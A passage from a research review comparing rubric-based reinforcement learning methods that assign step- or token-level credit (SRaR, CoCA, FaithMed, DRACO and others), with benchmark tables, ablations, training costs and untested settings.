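The improvement also appears on individual rubric items. Zhu and colleagues looked at the items that the untrained model had missed on medical questions. The model met 36.7% of them after RaR training and 46.3% after CoCA training. Of the items that the untrained model had already met, it lost 10.8% after RaR training and 8.6% after CoCA training. These results are consistent with credit reaching the right content, but a generally better model would show the same pattern.

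The gain depends on the model. It was 4.1 points with Qwen3-4B but only 1.3 with Olmo3-7B, which is from a different model family.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training FaithMed's search agents on seven medical benchmarks: with rewards for final answers alone, with an added process reward for the whole rollout, and with process rewards for individual turns. The lower half of the table covers models first trained on worked examples by DeepSeek-R1.

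| Model | Answers only (%) | With whole-rollout process reward (%) | With turn-level process reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after worked examples | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, after worked examples | 57.4 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

Turn-level rewards beat whole-rollout rewards in all four cases, by 2.4 to 6.3 points. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of step credit, although FaithMed also changes which turns it compares with each other. The gain over answer-only training averages 5.8 points for models without the worked examples, though the paper's introduction gives 10.8 points, which its results table doesn't support. After worked examples, the gain falls to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one, so models seem to learn much of the same thing from a stronger model's examples as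 from step rewards.

The gain is also uneven. More than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's improvement over answer-only training comes from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, where its score rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Its score on MMLU-Pro-Health fell by 2.6 points.

FaithMed multiplies its normalized step reward by 0.05 before adding it to the outcome advantage, which is hard to reconcile with SRaR's equal weighting of the two. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the outcome advantage would usually be much larger than a step reward this small. The step reward may therefore matter mainly in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since the outcome advantage is then zero.

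### Following instructions

*Rubrics to Tokens* tests token credit on instructions with several constraints, using three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers added token credit to each of two response-level rewards and compared the result with that reward alone. On average across the rewards, models and benchmarks, token credit added 2.5 percentage points to the share of prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint. The gains also held for Llama3.2-3B, which is not a Qwen model.

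The paper isolates token credit by changing how training weights the tokens. The table shows three benchmarks for Qwen3-4B. "Equal" is ordinary response-level training.

| Token weights | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | MulDimIF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.43 | 32.99 | 61.75 |
| Equal | 82.99 | 32.99 | 74.25 |
| From the trained discriminator | 85.21 | 34.69 | 76.75 |

The discriminator's weights scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than equal weights. Random weights lowered scores by much more than that on two of the benchmarks, and on IFEval they left the model 13 points below its score of 83.40% before training. CoCA's shuffled weights had a similar effect. These two independent experiments suggest that crediting the wrong tokens can hurt performance more than crediting the right ones helps. Neither tested whole steps, where misplaced credit should do less damage.

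Training on instructions had mixed effects on other abilities. Qwen3-4B gained 4.6 points on MATH-500 but lost 2.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

No test isolates the effect of step credit in ARCO, the method whose step scores should add up to the outcome. The tests described earlier varied the scorer but not where credit was placed, so they don't show how much of ARCO's lead of 0.8 to 2.8 points comes from crediting steps.

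### What it costs

Judging the rollouts is the main expense, and RaR needs almost as much judging as SRaR. SRaR's judge is an open model that researchers can run on their own hardware, but GPT-5 has to write all the rubrics before training starts.

Gandhi and colleagues paid $1,607 to use GPT-5.4 as DRACO's judge. At the same price per rollout, judging SRaR's 205,000 rollouts would cost about $34,000. The actual cost would probably be lower, because a mathematics solution is usually shorter than an agent's transcript and SRaR doesn't write new rubrics during training. Letting the policy judge itself cut DRACO's bill to $316 but lowered its score on the normal AppWorld test by 4.2 points.

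DRACO recovers some of this money later because the trained agent needs fewer turns. One pass over the 168 normal tasks cost $8.27, compared with $10.77 for the untrained model. At that rate, the savings would cover the GPT-5.4 bill after about 108,000 tasks, not counting the cost of the computers used for training.

Judging each step separately requires more calls to the judge model. If FaithMed's batch size of 32 refers to questions, its 300 updates produce 76,800 rollouts, each needing a judge call for every turn. ARCO also scores every action, but with a much smaller model.

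The token-level methods add modest computing. The discriminator in *Rubrics to Tokens* increased GPU time by 8.5%. CoCA's extra passes through the policy made training about 4% slower. In medicine, 400 updates took 38.8 hours with CoCA and 37.4 with RaR. Zhu and colleagues also found that CoCA passed RaR's best validation score after 12.1 hours, while RaR took 35.0 hours to reach it. If that speed-up holds elsewhere, token-level credit saves far more computing than it adds.

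### Untested models and domains

None of these experiments trained a policy with more than 32 billion parameters. SRaR's gain was smaller at 32 billion than at 8 billion, and FaithMed's was smaller at 4 billion than at 1.7 billion. Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect larger gains from larger models. Much larger models may also have less to learn from the same tasks. In Gandhi and colleagues' comparison, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which has about a trillion parameters, solved 89.9% of the normal AppWorld tasks without any training on AppWorld, 4.6 points more than DRACO.

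SRaR, DRACO and FaithMed used only Qwen models. SRaR and CoCA trained with thinking mode off, so neither shows how step-level or token-level credit affects the long exploratory reasoning of thinking models.

Xie and colleagues list scientific reasoning, tool use, multi-step factual questions and open-ended generation as untested for SRaR. Other methods cover some of these areas, but they use different rewards and assign credit differently. Direct comparisons are also scarce. Zhu and colleagues tested CoCA against seven alternatives, which did not include SRaR or DRACO. Of the seven, only CoRT, which scored 60.7%, redistributes a rubric reward within the response.
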